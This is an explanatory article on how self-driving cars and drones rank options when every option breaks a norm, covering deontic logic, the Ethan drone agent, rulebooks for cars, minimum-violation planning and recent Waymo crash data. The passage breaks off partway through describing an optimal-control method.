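# How self-driving cars and drones rank options that all do harm or break a rule

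## Choosing when every option breaks a rule

Throughout a trip, the software in a self-driving car or autonomous drone repeatedly generates several possible courses, predicts the outcome of each, and chooses one. Traffic law, air law, engineering limits and ordinary morality all restrict the choice. Usually at least one course respects every restriction. When none does, the software must still choose one, because continuing unchanged is also a course.

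Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph on a two-lane street when a child runs out between parked vehicles. Full braking in a straight line will not stop the car in time. Steering left would take it over a solid line towards an oncoming cyclist, and steering right would take it onto a pavement where people are standing. Or suppose a delivery drone loses battery power over a town and cannot reach its base. The school field below is full of pupils. A flat roof nearby is empty but lies inside airspace closed to drones, and the only other place the drone can reach is a road with traffic.

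A *norm* is any requirement the machine should respect, whether moral, legal or technical. An *option* is one course of action open to the machine, such as a trajectory for a car or a flight plan for a drone. A *violation* is an option's breach of a norm. Designers record it either as yes or no or as a degree, since a car can cross a solid line by ten centimetres or by two metres. *Harm* is damage to a person, animal, object or other protected interest, and its *severity* is how bad it is if it happens. *Expected harm*, which engineers often call risk, is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. An option can therefore risk a more severe harm than another and still have the lower expected harm. If braking leaves a 60% chance of hitting the child at low speed, with a severity of 10 on a 100-point scale, the expected harm is 6. If steering left brings a 5% chance of hitting the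 cyclist, with a severity of 80, the expected harm is 4.

The simplest way to make a machine respect norms is to give it a list of prohibitions. The software rejects any option that violates the list and chooses freely among the rest. In the two emergencies above, this procedure rejects every option. It also ignores how serious each violation is, so it treats clipping a painted line the same as running over a child. Suspending the list doesn't solve the problem, because that allows every option again, including the worst.

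Designers can add a default, such as "stop", for when no options are left on the list. This default is itself a ranking, made in advance without knowledge of the situation. Stopping also has drawbacks, since a stopped car can block others, and a drone with a dying battery cannot stop at all. In December 2025 a substation fire put out the traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. The driverless taxis of Waymo, the largest American operator, treated dead signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. Slotkin (2026) writes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that the requests came faster than the staff could clear them, and some cars stood at dark junctions with their lights blinking while human drivers cut around them. Nobody was hurt, and the company reported that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that night.

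Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, define a dilemma broadly as a choice among options that each violate some "considered judgment", meaning a common-sense agreement about what is good or bad. They also doubt that absolute prohibitions will work any better for machines than they have for people. Philosophers often use "dilemma" more strictly, for a case in which every choice is wrong and no duty overrides the others. Ladd (2021), in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, argues that Philippa Foot's runaway tram, a thought experiment that researchers later adapted for surveys, is not a dilemma in this strict sense and was never meant as one. The broad definition is the useful one for an engineer, because the machine has to act whether or not its best option also counts as wrong.

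### Duties that begin where another duty ends

Logicians faced the same difficulty well before anyone programmed a self-driving car. Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation and permission. In its standard version, O(p) means "it ought to be that p" and is true when p holds in every ideal world, a world in which nobody breaks a duty. This definition is also a filter, because it separates ideal worlds from all others but does not distinguish among the others.

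In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed what goes wrong, with four sentences that seem perfectly consistent:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The third sentence is a *contrary-to-duty* obligation, one that applies once Jones has failed in a duty. With g for going and t for telling, the standard system derives O(t) from O(g) and O(g → t), so Jones ought to tell them. From "if not g, then O(not t)" and the fact that he stays home, it derives O(not t), so he ought not to tell them. The system does not allow both. Rewriting the third sentence as O(not g → not t) removes the contradiction, but the new version follows from the first sentence alone. So does the opposite advice, O(not g → t), because Jones goes in every ideal world,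 and any claim about what holds if he stays home is therefore trivially true there.

James Forrester's "gentle murder" case, from 1984, is starker. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Smith does murder Jones, so he ought to murder Jones gently. Murdering someone gently entails murdering them, and in the standard system, whatever an obligatory act entails is also obligatory. So Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the first premise. Some logicians reply that the argument confuses the scope of "ought", which applies to the gentleness and not to the murder. Others reject the rule about entailments.

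A more general repair, which Bengt Hansson and David Lewis developed from the late 1960s, ranks worlds from better to worse instead of sorting them into two bins. Duties become conditional, and O(q | p) means that q holds in all the best of the worlds where p holds. If worlds without murder rank highest, then worlds with gentle murder, then worlds with brutal murder, Smith ought not to murder, because the best worlds contain no murder. Given that he murders, he ought to do it gently, because the best worlds in which he murders are those where he does it gently. It no longer follows that he ought to murder. Chisholm's sentences are all true together if going and telling ranks first, followed by going unannounced, staying home in silence, and staying home after promising to come.

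The car's emergency fits the same scheme. The worlds in which the car breaks no norm are still the best ones, but unlike Smith, who could simply refrain, the car cannot reach them, so the order identifies the best of those it can reach. A conditional duty guides action only when the violation really is unavoidable, and treating a machine's own earlier choices as fixed facts would excuse its violations too easily. "Given that the car is going too fast to stop, brake as hard as possible" is sound advice at the last second, but it leaves open whether the car should have been going that fast.

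### Generate, score, order

The logic shows what follows from a ranking of worlds, but it does not supply the ranking. Charisi and colleagues describe the practical need: "Prescriptions of good behaviour suffice for people, for machines we need algorithms." The algorithms built or proposed to produce a ranking differ a great deal, but nearly all have three steps.

The machine first generates options. It can only consider a limited number before it must act, so it may miss the best one. It then predicts the outcome of each option and scores the violations. The scores can be yes-or-no marks against a list of principles, degrees of violation, or probabilities and severities of injury. Finally, it ranks the options by score and chooses one of those ranked highest. Ethan, an agent that Louise Dennis and colleagues designed for unmanned aircraft, works this way with yes-or-no marks.

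Most of the moral argument is about how to rank the options. Under a *strict priority* order, also called lexicographic, a lower-ranked norm matters only when the options tie on every higher-ranked one. If injury ranks above property damage, no number of dented cars outweighs a broken leg. A *weighted sum* multiplies each harm by a weight and adds the results, so enough dented cars can outweigh the broken leg. The steps before ranking can affect the outcome just as much. If the software mistakes a child for a drifting plastic bag, every ordering rule will give the wrong answer.

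### Whether such cases occur

Many people who know the industry think the problem is imaginary. David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth in *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, an August 2026 interview in Caradisiac. He thinks a self-driving car should, in theory, never get into a position where it cannot prevent the accident. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that crash dilemmas draw attention away from mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a blocked view or turning across oncoming traffic, where the ethical questions are at least as hard. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had pointed out in 2016 that the trolley problem stipulates who will die on each track. A car works with probabilities, and reasoning about risks to people differs from reasoning about certain deaths.

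The crash records give the sceptics some support. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By its own comparison, its cars had 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas, and 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected at the human rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, has checked a smaller sample. The institute's article *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco and no lower in Austin, where the sample was small. The full study, *Rise of the machines* by Teoh and colleagues (2026), found that the automated cars were unlikely to be the striking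 vehicle or the main contributor.

Driverless car crashes seldom look like a choice between victims, since the car has often already stopped. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared federal reports on driverless cars with a national sample of human drivers' crashes from 2021 to 2024. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was standing still at impact in 65% of cases, against 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. Where one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%.

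Still, crash records are a poor way to count hard choices. They cover only collisions, so a car that swerved towards one person to spare another, and missed both, may not appear in them. Operators' reports describe what the car did but leave out the options that its planner scored and rejected.

### The Santa Monica collision

A recent collision bears on Twohig's claim. At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right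 headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), police told reporters that she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

None of these accounts mentions a second person whom the car might have hit instead. The important measure in this case is how much speed the car lost before contact. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that it slowed from about 17 mph to under 6, and that a model of a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14. Energy grows with the square of speed, so at 6 mph the car carried less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14. If the model is right, the collision was much less severe than it would have been with that driver. The NTSB's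 account gives no impact speed to compare with Waymo's.

The comparison also starts both drivers from "this same situation", including the car's approach speed. It therefore measures braking and leaves out whether a careful person would have been driving slower past a line of cars outside a school. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating that question. According to its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigation covers whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby, and whether it adhered to posted speed limits. The limit where the girl was hit was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably above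 the lower limit moments before. That is plausible, since a car going 17 mph covers 40 feet in about a second and a half, but the NTSB has not given the car's speed inside the zone or determined a cause yet.

A difference of 2 mph may have mattered a good deal. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount over a given distance. On Waymo's figures, that amount was at least 17² − 6², or 253. For a car that began braking at the same point at 15 mph, the square of its speed would have been only 225, so it would have stopped short of the girl. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded speeds and assumes that the brakes worked evenly. But it suggests that, in practice, Twohig's claim would require cars to avoid such situations by passing every parked van and every queue slowly enough to stop for anyone who might be behind it.

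No operator could run a service on those terms everywhere. The best reply to the sceptics is that ordinary driving constantly trades small risks between people. A car overtaking a cyclist can leave the cyclist another half metre of room only by moving half a metre closer to oncoming traffic. The difference on any single pass is tiny, but suppose a car faces one such choice per mile, and its lane position shifts a one-in-ten-million chance of a crash from the cyclist to the people in the oncoming car. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, that setting would move about 27 crashes from cyclists to people in oncoming cars, even though no single choice was dramatic.

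On this view, the uncertainty that Nyholm and Smids stress makes a ranking more necessary. A ban on exposing anyone to any risk would rule out every option on every journey, just as the list of prohibitions did in the two emergencies. Passing the queue in Santa Monica at 10 mph instead of 17 would have protected the children in it better and delayed the traffic behind by a few seconds. A company has to set in its software how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk before the car leaves the depot, and the same setting then applies on every similar street.

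## Ranking drone flight plans by the gravest principle they break

One way to fix such a setting in advance is to list a few principles, rank them by how grave it is to break each one, and have the machine choose the option whose violations are least grave. Ethan, the agent for unmanned aircraft, works this way. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, described it in 2013, and a journal version followed in 2016.

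Ethan is a belief-desire-intention program. It keeps current facts (its "beliefs"), goals, and a library of plans. A programmer wrote the plans beforehand and specified when each one applies. These plans are enough for normal flight. They follow the Rules of the Air, aviation's counterpart to the highway code, and the designers treat them as ethical by default.

Ethical reasoning starts only when no plan in the library applies or the one the aircraft has tried isn't working. Ethan rules out any plan it has already used for the current goal. It then sends an outside route planner the goal and the principles that matter in this phase of flight. The planner returns new routes, each labelled with the principles it risks breaking, and Ethan ranks them. The planner could do the ranking, but Dennis and colleagues preferred to keep the aircraft's priorities private.

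The labels are based on four general principles, in descending order of gravity: not to harm people, not to harm animals, not to damage the aircraft and not to damage property. These are too abstract to check directly, because moving ten metres to the left may be harmless in the air but dangerous on the ground. So for each phase of flight, the designers list concrete outcomes and give each a rank, with higher numbers for graver violations. All four principles apply at the same time, whereas in Chisholm's puzzle the lesser duty applies only once Jones has failed in the main one.

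### The plan order

Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of principles that plans p₁ and p₂ break. Plan p₁ is more ethical than p₂ if either of these conditions holds:

1. S₂ contains a principle of higher rank than every principle in S₁.
2. At some rank i, S₁ contains fewer principles than S₂, and at every rank above i the two sets match one for one.

If neither plan beats the other, they are equally ethical.

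The 2013 text prints condition 1 with S₂ in both places. That must be a misprint, since no principle can outrank every member of a set it belongs to. The version above follows the lecture slides *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023), which compare the worst violation of one plan with the worst violation of the other. The misprint changes no decision, because p₁ has no violation at the rank of p₂'s worst, and condition 2 already covers that case.

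Both conditions therefore reduce to one comparison. Write nᵢ(p) for the number of rank-i principles that plan p breaks, and let m be the highest rank at which the two plans' numbers differ. Then

p₁ is more ethical than p₂ if and only if nₘ(p₁) < nₘ(p₂).

This is a strict priority order, with a count at each rank. Small changes in wording can alter it. In the slides' version, when the worst violations of two plans are equally grave, the better plan is the one with fewer violations in total, whatever their rank. Suppose p₁ breaks one principle of rank 4 and one of rank 3, while p₂ breaks a different principle of rank 4, one of rank 2 and one of rank 1. Under the 2013 definition, p₂ is better because it breaks nothing at rank 3, but under the slides' wording, p₁ is better because it has two violations rather than three.

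### Three emergencies

Dennis and colleagues developed their test cases with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three places:

| Landing site | Principles at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
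| Field with people in it | People (5), 500-foot low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot low-flying rule (2) |

At rank 5, the field with people has one violation and the others have none, so it is eliminated, even though it breaks fewer principles than the power-line field. At rank 4, the power-line field and the road have one violation each. At rank 3, the power-line field has one and the road has none, so the aircraft lands on the road without ranks 2 and 1 being compared.

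The result depends on how finely the designers divide their principles. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, retell the case with only the four general principles and add an empty field as an option, which breaks none of them. Under these broader principles, the road and the power-line field tie because both break only "do not damage property". The road won in the original case only because the list had separate entries for infrastructure, objects on the ground and the aircraft itself.

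In another case, the drone's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off, with a manned aircraft crossing the runway ahead. Turning left risks damaging the drone (rank 1) and the runway lights (2). Turning right risks damaging the drone (1) and hitting a member of the airport staff (3). Going straight on risks hitting the manned aircraft (4). Ethan turns left. The scenario places runway lights on both sides, but the label for the right turn omits them. This doesn't change the result, because the risk to the staff member already makes the right turn worse than the left.

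In the remaining case, an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. Ethan turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three options. A left turn breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2), an emergency landing risks violations at ranks 2, 3 and 4, and a return to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). Ethan turns left, but the intruder matches the move. The two remaining plans have the same worst violation, but returning to base has no others, so Ethan tries it next, and it works.

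### What the model checker proved

A model checker follows every path a program could take in a finite setting and checks a logical formula along each one, whereas an ordinary test runs the program on only some inputs. Dennis and colleagues used a checker that executes the agent's actual code on the intruder case, allowing the intruder to appear or vanish at any moment and each plan to succeed or fail. For each of the four principles in that case, they proved that whenever the chosen plan breaks the principle, every plan not yet tried breaks that principle or one at least as grave. Each proof covered 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

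These four formulas constrain only the worst violation. If Ethan had picked the emergency landing over the return to base after the left turn failed, all four would still hold, because the return also risks a rank-4 violation. Dennis and colleagues write that further properties of the same kind can show that the agent always picks the best plan. Dennis also describes a more general check, in which the plans have no content and the checker tries every combination of violated principles.

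In the journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) qualify the result by saying that the agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner labels a crowded field as empty, Ethan can land there and the proof still holds.

The proof also holds for any ranking, including a terrible one. One code listing in the 2013 paper prints the brake-failure ranks in reverse order, with damage to the drone at 4 and a collision with a manned aircraft at 1. This is probably a misprint, since the text gives the opposite order and reports a left turn. But if Ethan used those numbers and still treated higher ranks as worse, the worst violation would rank 1 for going straight on and 4 for either turn. The drone would drive at the manned aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that this was the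 least unethical plan by that ranking.

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that the specification is the right one. Dennis and Fisher apply this distinction to machine ethics. Some designers hope to validate a list of priorities by having the people affected approve it. Dennis and Fisher doubt that this is enough, partly because they worked on a smart home where a rule that had looked reasonable stopped the house from evacuating people in a fire.

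They suggest checking the ranking against scenarios where the right answer is clear. In the low-fuel case, they expected the aircraft to land on a road only if no empty field was available, and checked whether the ranking met this expectation for every combination of available sites. This method can expose a bad ranking, but only where people already agree on what the machine should do. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a related idea from Arkoudas and colleagues, an "ethical Turing test" that compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. That test covers harder cases, though ethicists may disagree about them.

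### A robot governed by Asimov's laws

A strict priority order can also use measurements instead of yes-or-no labels. For *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built a governor, a separate layer of software that checks a robot's proposed tasks before it acts. They tested it with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics: a robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

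In the experiment, a second robot played a person walking unknowingly towards a dangerous object. The governor simulated each task and recorded how close the "person" and the robot would come to danger, and how close the robot would get to its goal. If every ordinary task left the person too near the danger, a planner added three tasks that each sent the robot to a point on the person's predicted path, so that the person would stop to avoid a collision. The governor then compared the tasks law by law. Two lower rules decided between tasks that were otherwise equal. If the person was far from danger, tasks with a longer wait at the meeting point ranked higher, because the wait gave a margin for error. If the person was close to danger, tasks with a shorter walk ranked higher, because walking robots can fall over.

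Two tasks that both leave the person at some risk would tie in Ethan, but they need not tie here, because one may keep the person further away. However, exact ties between distances are rare, so the lower laws would seldom matter unless the designer treated small differences as equal.

Asimov's laws also give no way to choose between two people in danger when the robot can save only one. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge this and do not propose the laws as a workable code. For the proof, the team gave the governor's decision module every possible pattern of preferences among two or three tasks. Dennis and Fisher report that the team verified that the robot broke the third law only when every other task broke the first or second. They add that the proof did not check whether the laws match anyone's values.

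### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Ethan does not measure how badly a plan breaks a principle. A landing that scratches a fence gets the same label as one that flattens it. Later rule hierarchies for cars address this problem by measuring the extent of each violation. Ethan also does not count how many people a plan might hurt. A landing that might hurt one person and a landing that might hurt ten each break "do not collide with people" once, so they tie if nothing else separates them. Ethan even picks the landing that might hurt ten if it breaks no other principle and the landing that might hurt one also risks scratching the drone.

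The labels also leave out probability. They record only that a plan "risks" a violation, so a field with one walker at its far edge gets the same rank-5 mark as a field packed with spectators. Ethan would choose a plan certain to damage critical infrastructure over one with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the walker. Designers could have the planner ignore risks below a threshold, but that threshold would then decide many cases before the ranking began. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, list severity and uncertainty among the things that labels may need to record, and say this is not well understood.

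Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, had already tried a method that counts people. Their program reworks an earlier robot controller by Alan Winfield's team and gives every predicted outcome a severity score. On the scale suggested for the original robot, a safe person scores 0, a collision 4 and a fall into a hole 10. The program adds up the scores for all the humans, keeps the actions with the lowest total, and considers the robot only when choosing among them. Ten people in the hole count ten times as much as one. But adding scores also lets several lesser harms outweigh a graver one, so three people bumped (12) is worse than one person in the hole (10).

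The same study found that a correct ranking does not guarantee a good outcome. The model checker proved that the program followed its priorities, yet in a simulation on a five-by-five grid, one of two humans fell into the hole with a probability of about 72%. The robot made its first move before it could detect that anyone was in danger, and that move often left the hole between the robot and the person. The program looked only one action ahead, so it could not avoid moves that would later leave it with only bad options. A drone that ranks emergency landings well has the same weakness if nothing in its normal planning keeps it within reach of an empty field.

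Ethan's designers also have to know every context in advance, and they assume that the aircraft is in only one at a time. Suppose it is landing and avoiding an intruder at once. The landing list treats harming animals as worse than damaging the drone, and the avoidance list treats breaking the turn-right rule as worse than damaging the drone, but neither compares harming animals with breaking the rule. The combined ranking is then only a pre-order, which leaves some pairs uncompared, so Ethan has no basis for choosing between a plan that endangers sheep and one that turns the wrong way. For unfamiliar places, Dennis and colleagues suggest as future work that the surroundings could have their own software agent, which would tell an arriving aircraft what counts as breaking each principle there.

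The biggest assumption concerns the planner. In all three emergencies, Dennis and colleagues used stand-ins that returned fixed routes with fixed labels. A real planner would have to recognise people, power lines and traffic from the air, predict where the aircraft would come down, and label each route accordingly within seconds. Much of the difficulty of the decision lies in these steps, which the proofs do not cover.

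### Formal work on drone dilemmas since Ethan

Later studies have checked larger systems but still make these assumptions. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) models teams of drones and human commanders in disaster relief. In one of its dilemmas, a drone above a football match is seconds from losing power and can either fall into the stadium or climb and hit a small passenger aircraft. Engineers assign each consequence a numerical utility in advance. A utilitarian rule permits the action with the highest utility. A do-no-harm rule permits only actions whose utility is zero or more, so if both crashes score below zero, the drone has no permitted action, just as it would under a plain list of prohibitions.

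The study checked 31 formulas in 9.5 seconds on a model of 11 agents with about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states. Ethan had only 54 states, but the Ethan team ran the agent's own code, whereas this checker worked on an abstract description of the agents. The 11-agent model also includes a human veto. If a failing drone can crash only into its team's hangar or a public car park full of vehicles, it must ask the team's tactical commander for permission to hit the hangar. If the commander refuses, it hits the car park. The formulas guarantee that the drone obeys the commander, even though this lets the team protect its own equipment at strangers' expense.

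In 2025, Ghosh and Smith adapted Ethan's airport setting in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*. They label each action obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and delete the forbidden ones before searching for a safe route to take-off. Their queries were fast, taking between 41 and 116 milliseconds with up to 40 obstacles. But the method filters actions without ranking them, so it can't choose between routes when all of them are forbidden. A 2026 follow-up by the same researchers adds changing surroundings and multiple agents, again with a drone as the test case.

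Other researchers test behaviour instead of proving properties of the code. *REBAR* (2026) scores a small military drone that searches for targets such as a mobile radar and reports them. The framework divides five ethical principles into 135 things an assessor can observe. These scores can reveal perception errors that a proof about labels would miss, but they cover only the situations tested.

Ethan's ordering has since reappeared in work on training AI models. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes giving a model explicit, machine-checkable values during its development as well as when it acts. Like Ethan, the program counts each option's violations at every priority level and compares the counts starting with the highest level. If an attacker asks where someone is hiding, telling the truth violates "protection of life" (priority 100) and lying violates "truthfulness" (50),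 so the program ranks lying above telling the truth. Nobody has to write an exception for attackers, and the lie is still recorded as a violation.

Drechsler and Plump add two features. Designers can mark a rule as hard, and the program rejects any option that breaks it unless every option breaks a hard rule. In practice this puts the rule above all the others. Their example of a hard rule is non-discrimination, so the program would choose an option that endangers a life over one that discriminates. In Ethan's low-fuel case, making the 500-foot rule hard would change nothing, because all three landings break it.

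The other addition is that when two options have the same number of violations at every level, the program reports that its values do not decide between them. Drechsler and Plump warn that an arbitrary tie-breaker would give a false impression of ethical certainty. They suggest asking a person, adding more principles or falling back on a non-ethical goal. A drone low on fuel may have no time for the first two, so its designers would have to choose that goal before take-off.

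## Rule hierarchies for cars that measure how far each rule is broken

In 2019 engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the parts supplier Aptiv, published a format that measures how far each rule is broken instead of using yes-or-no labels like Ethan's. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a *rulebook* as a set of rules with priorities among them. An outcome is the motion of every road user in the scene, including the car. Each rule is a function that takes a predicted outcome and returns a number. Zero means full compliance, and a higher number means a worse violation.

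The format does not rule out any option as infeasible. Censi and colleagues write that when every outcome is catastrophic, the car "must keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option". Each rule therefore has to specify how bad each possible violation is.

If the speed limit is 45 km/h, a yes-or-no rule scores 0 when the car stays below the limit and 1 otherwise. Once the car has a good reason to exceed the limit, this rule no longer restrains it, because 46 km/h and 90 km/h both score 1. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. Suppose one way of overtaking keeps the car above the limit for four seconds with a peak of 50 km/h, and another for two seconds with a peak of 60 km/h. By time alone the scores are 4 and 2, so the faster pass is better. With the excess included they are 4 × 5 = 20 and 2 × 15 = 30, so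 the slower pass is better. Whoever writes the formula therefore decides how to weigh the length of a violation against its size before anyone sets the rule's priority.

For collisions with people, their example of a score is the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. If the car cannot avoid hitting someone, it brakes as hard as it can, because a slower impact lowers the score. The score also rises with the number of people hit, which did not affect Ethan's labels. But a child and an adult who absorb the same energy count as equally harmed.

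### When one outcome is at least as good as another

A rulebook orders its rules only partly. One rule can rank above another, the two can share a rank, or the rulebook can leave their relation open. With r(x) for the score of outcome x on rule r, x is at least as good as y if:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y).

In words, x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on some more important rule. Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane and the car is going too fast to stop. Trajectory x swerves over a double solid line into the empty oncoming lane and misses the obstacle. Trajectory y stays in lane and hits it. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line, so x may do worse than y on the line rule.

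Outcome x is at least as good as y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher rule. Here x does worse only on the line rule and does better on the collision rule above it, so x is at least as good as y. The reverse is not true, because y does worse on the collision rule and does not do better on any higher rule. Outcome x is therefore strictly better. With an oncoming car in the other lane, both trajectories would end in a collision, and nuTonomy's engineers handled that case by placing collisions for which the car is at fault above other collisions in the hierarchy.

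If all the rules are ranked one after another with no ties, the definition gives a strict priority order. If two rules share a rank or have no stated relation, an outcome that does better on one and worse on the other is neither better nor worse overall, unless a higher-ranked rule determines which is better.

### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues show the effect with a vehicle approaching an obstacle. They use yes-or-no scores for simplicity, except for path length:

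| Rule | a: blocked by the obstacle | b: passes close, in lane | c: crosses the lane boundary | d: crosses it on a longer path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Obstacle clearance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Path length | shortest | second | third | longest |

Blockage ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance rank between them, with no stated order between the two. Trajectory a loses to all the others because it does worst on blockage. Trajectories c and d tie on everything except path length, where c does better, so c beats d.

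That settles four of the six pairs, but the rulebook doesn't rank b against c or b against d. Trajectory b does worse than c on clearance, and c does worse than b on lane keeping. The only rule ranked above clearance or lane keeping is blockage, on which b and c tie. The car may choose either b or c, since no other trajectory ranks above either.

Adding one more priority removes this freedom. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a. The team tested both versions on the planning system of nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. They scored clearance as the distance by which the car fell short of a set gap. With lane keeping first, the planned path stayed in lane and passed the stationary vehicle too closely. With clearance first, it crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. Under this scoring,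 when clearance ranks first, one more centimetre of it outweighs any amount of lane crossing until the car has the full gap.

### What can be added without reversing the order

Censi and colleagues want regulators to write the most important rules and priorities, after a public debate, and manufacturers to fill in the rest. This division of labour needs a guarantee that a manufacturer's additions will not overturn the regulator's decisions. The team proves one for three operations:

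- *Priority refinement* adds a priority between rules whose relation was open, as in the obstacle example.
- *Rule aggregation* merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights.
- *Rule augmentation* adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

After any of these operations, an outcome that was strictly better than another is still strictly better. The operations can also rank pairs that were uncompared, and a new bottom rule can break ties. The guarantee does not cover rules added higher up, because a new top rule can reverse any earlier preference and a new middle rule can reverse preferences that depended on the rules below it. A new rule with no stated relation to the old ones can also leave two outcomes uncompared when one used to be better.

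A rule hierarchy ranks rules instead of weighting them, but it still needs weights when it adds up the scores of equally ranked rules. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes weighted methods as the special case in which all rules are equally important. Under the 2019 definition, however, equal importance only lets options be compared rule by rule, which leaves many pairs unranked, so someone still has to choose the weights. nuTonomy's engineers chose them for a lane change near a junction, where one rule penalised changing lanes too close to the junction and another penalised sharp turning. They gave both rules the same rank and added the scores, and the planned path changed with the weight on turning.

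Much could be left to manufacturers. In 2019, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for driving without a human in a limited area. The team estimated that covering all of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups, including rules for rare cases, such as not scaring farm animals. The only part of the ranking they regarded as settled was human safety at the top. An engineer who discovers late that a rule is missing will often want to add it somewhere in the middle, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

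### Searching for the least violation

A rulebook only ranks trajectories, so nuTonomy needed a way to find good ones. It used *minimum-violation planning*, which Emilio Frazzoli, who also co-wrote the rulebooks paper, had developed with other roboticists from 2013. The planner draws a graph whose points are possible states of the car and whose links are short movements between them. Each link has a list of violation scores, starting with the most important rule. The planner adds up the scores for each rule along a path and searches for the path with the lowest totals, comparing the most important rule first and using lower-priority rules only to break ties. A navigation app finds the shortest route in the same way, but it adds up distances instead of lists of scores.

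The search is fast because it can discard paths early. If two partial paths reach the same point, any continuation adds the same amounts to both scores, so the planner keeps only the better path. This works for scores that add up, such as seconds over the limit, but not for scores such as the closest approach to a pedestrian. Suppose one path has passed within two metres of someone and another within one metre, so the planner drops the second. If the only way forward passes within half a metre of someone, both paths would end up with the same clearance score. A lower-priority rule should then decide between them, and the dropped path may have been better on that rule.

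In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues object that earlier work of this kind ignored how a vehicle moves or used very simple models of it. Many of the team, including Frazzoli, worked at Motional, which grew out of Aptiv's self-driving business. Their method computes steering and acceleration directly. It requires a complete ranking, in which any two rules either share a rank or one ranks above the other.

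The test rulebook has eight rules. Keeping clear of pedestrians ranks highest and minimum speed ranks lowest, just below lane keeping and comfort, which share a rank. The other rules cover parked vehicles, moving vehicles, the edge of the road and maximum speed. Each rule has a violation score between 0 and 1. The pedestrian score is based on how far the car falls short of a required distance, which grows with its speed. It combines the largest shortfall for each pedestrian, and coming too close to two people scores about 1.4 times as much as coming equally close to one.

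The software then works through the groups of rules as follows:

1. It looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule and stays within the car's physical limits.
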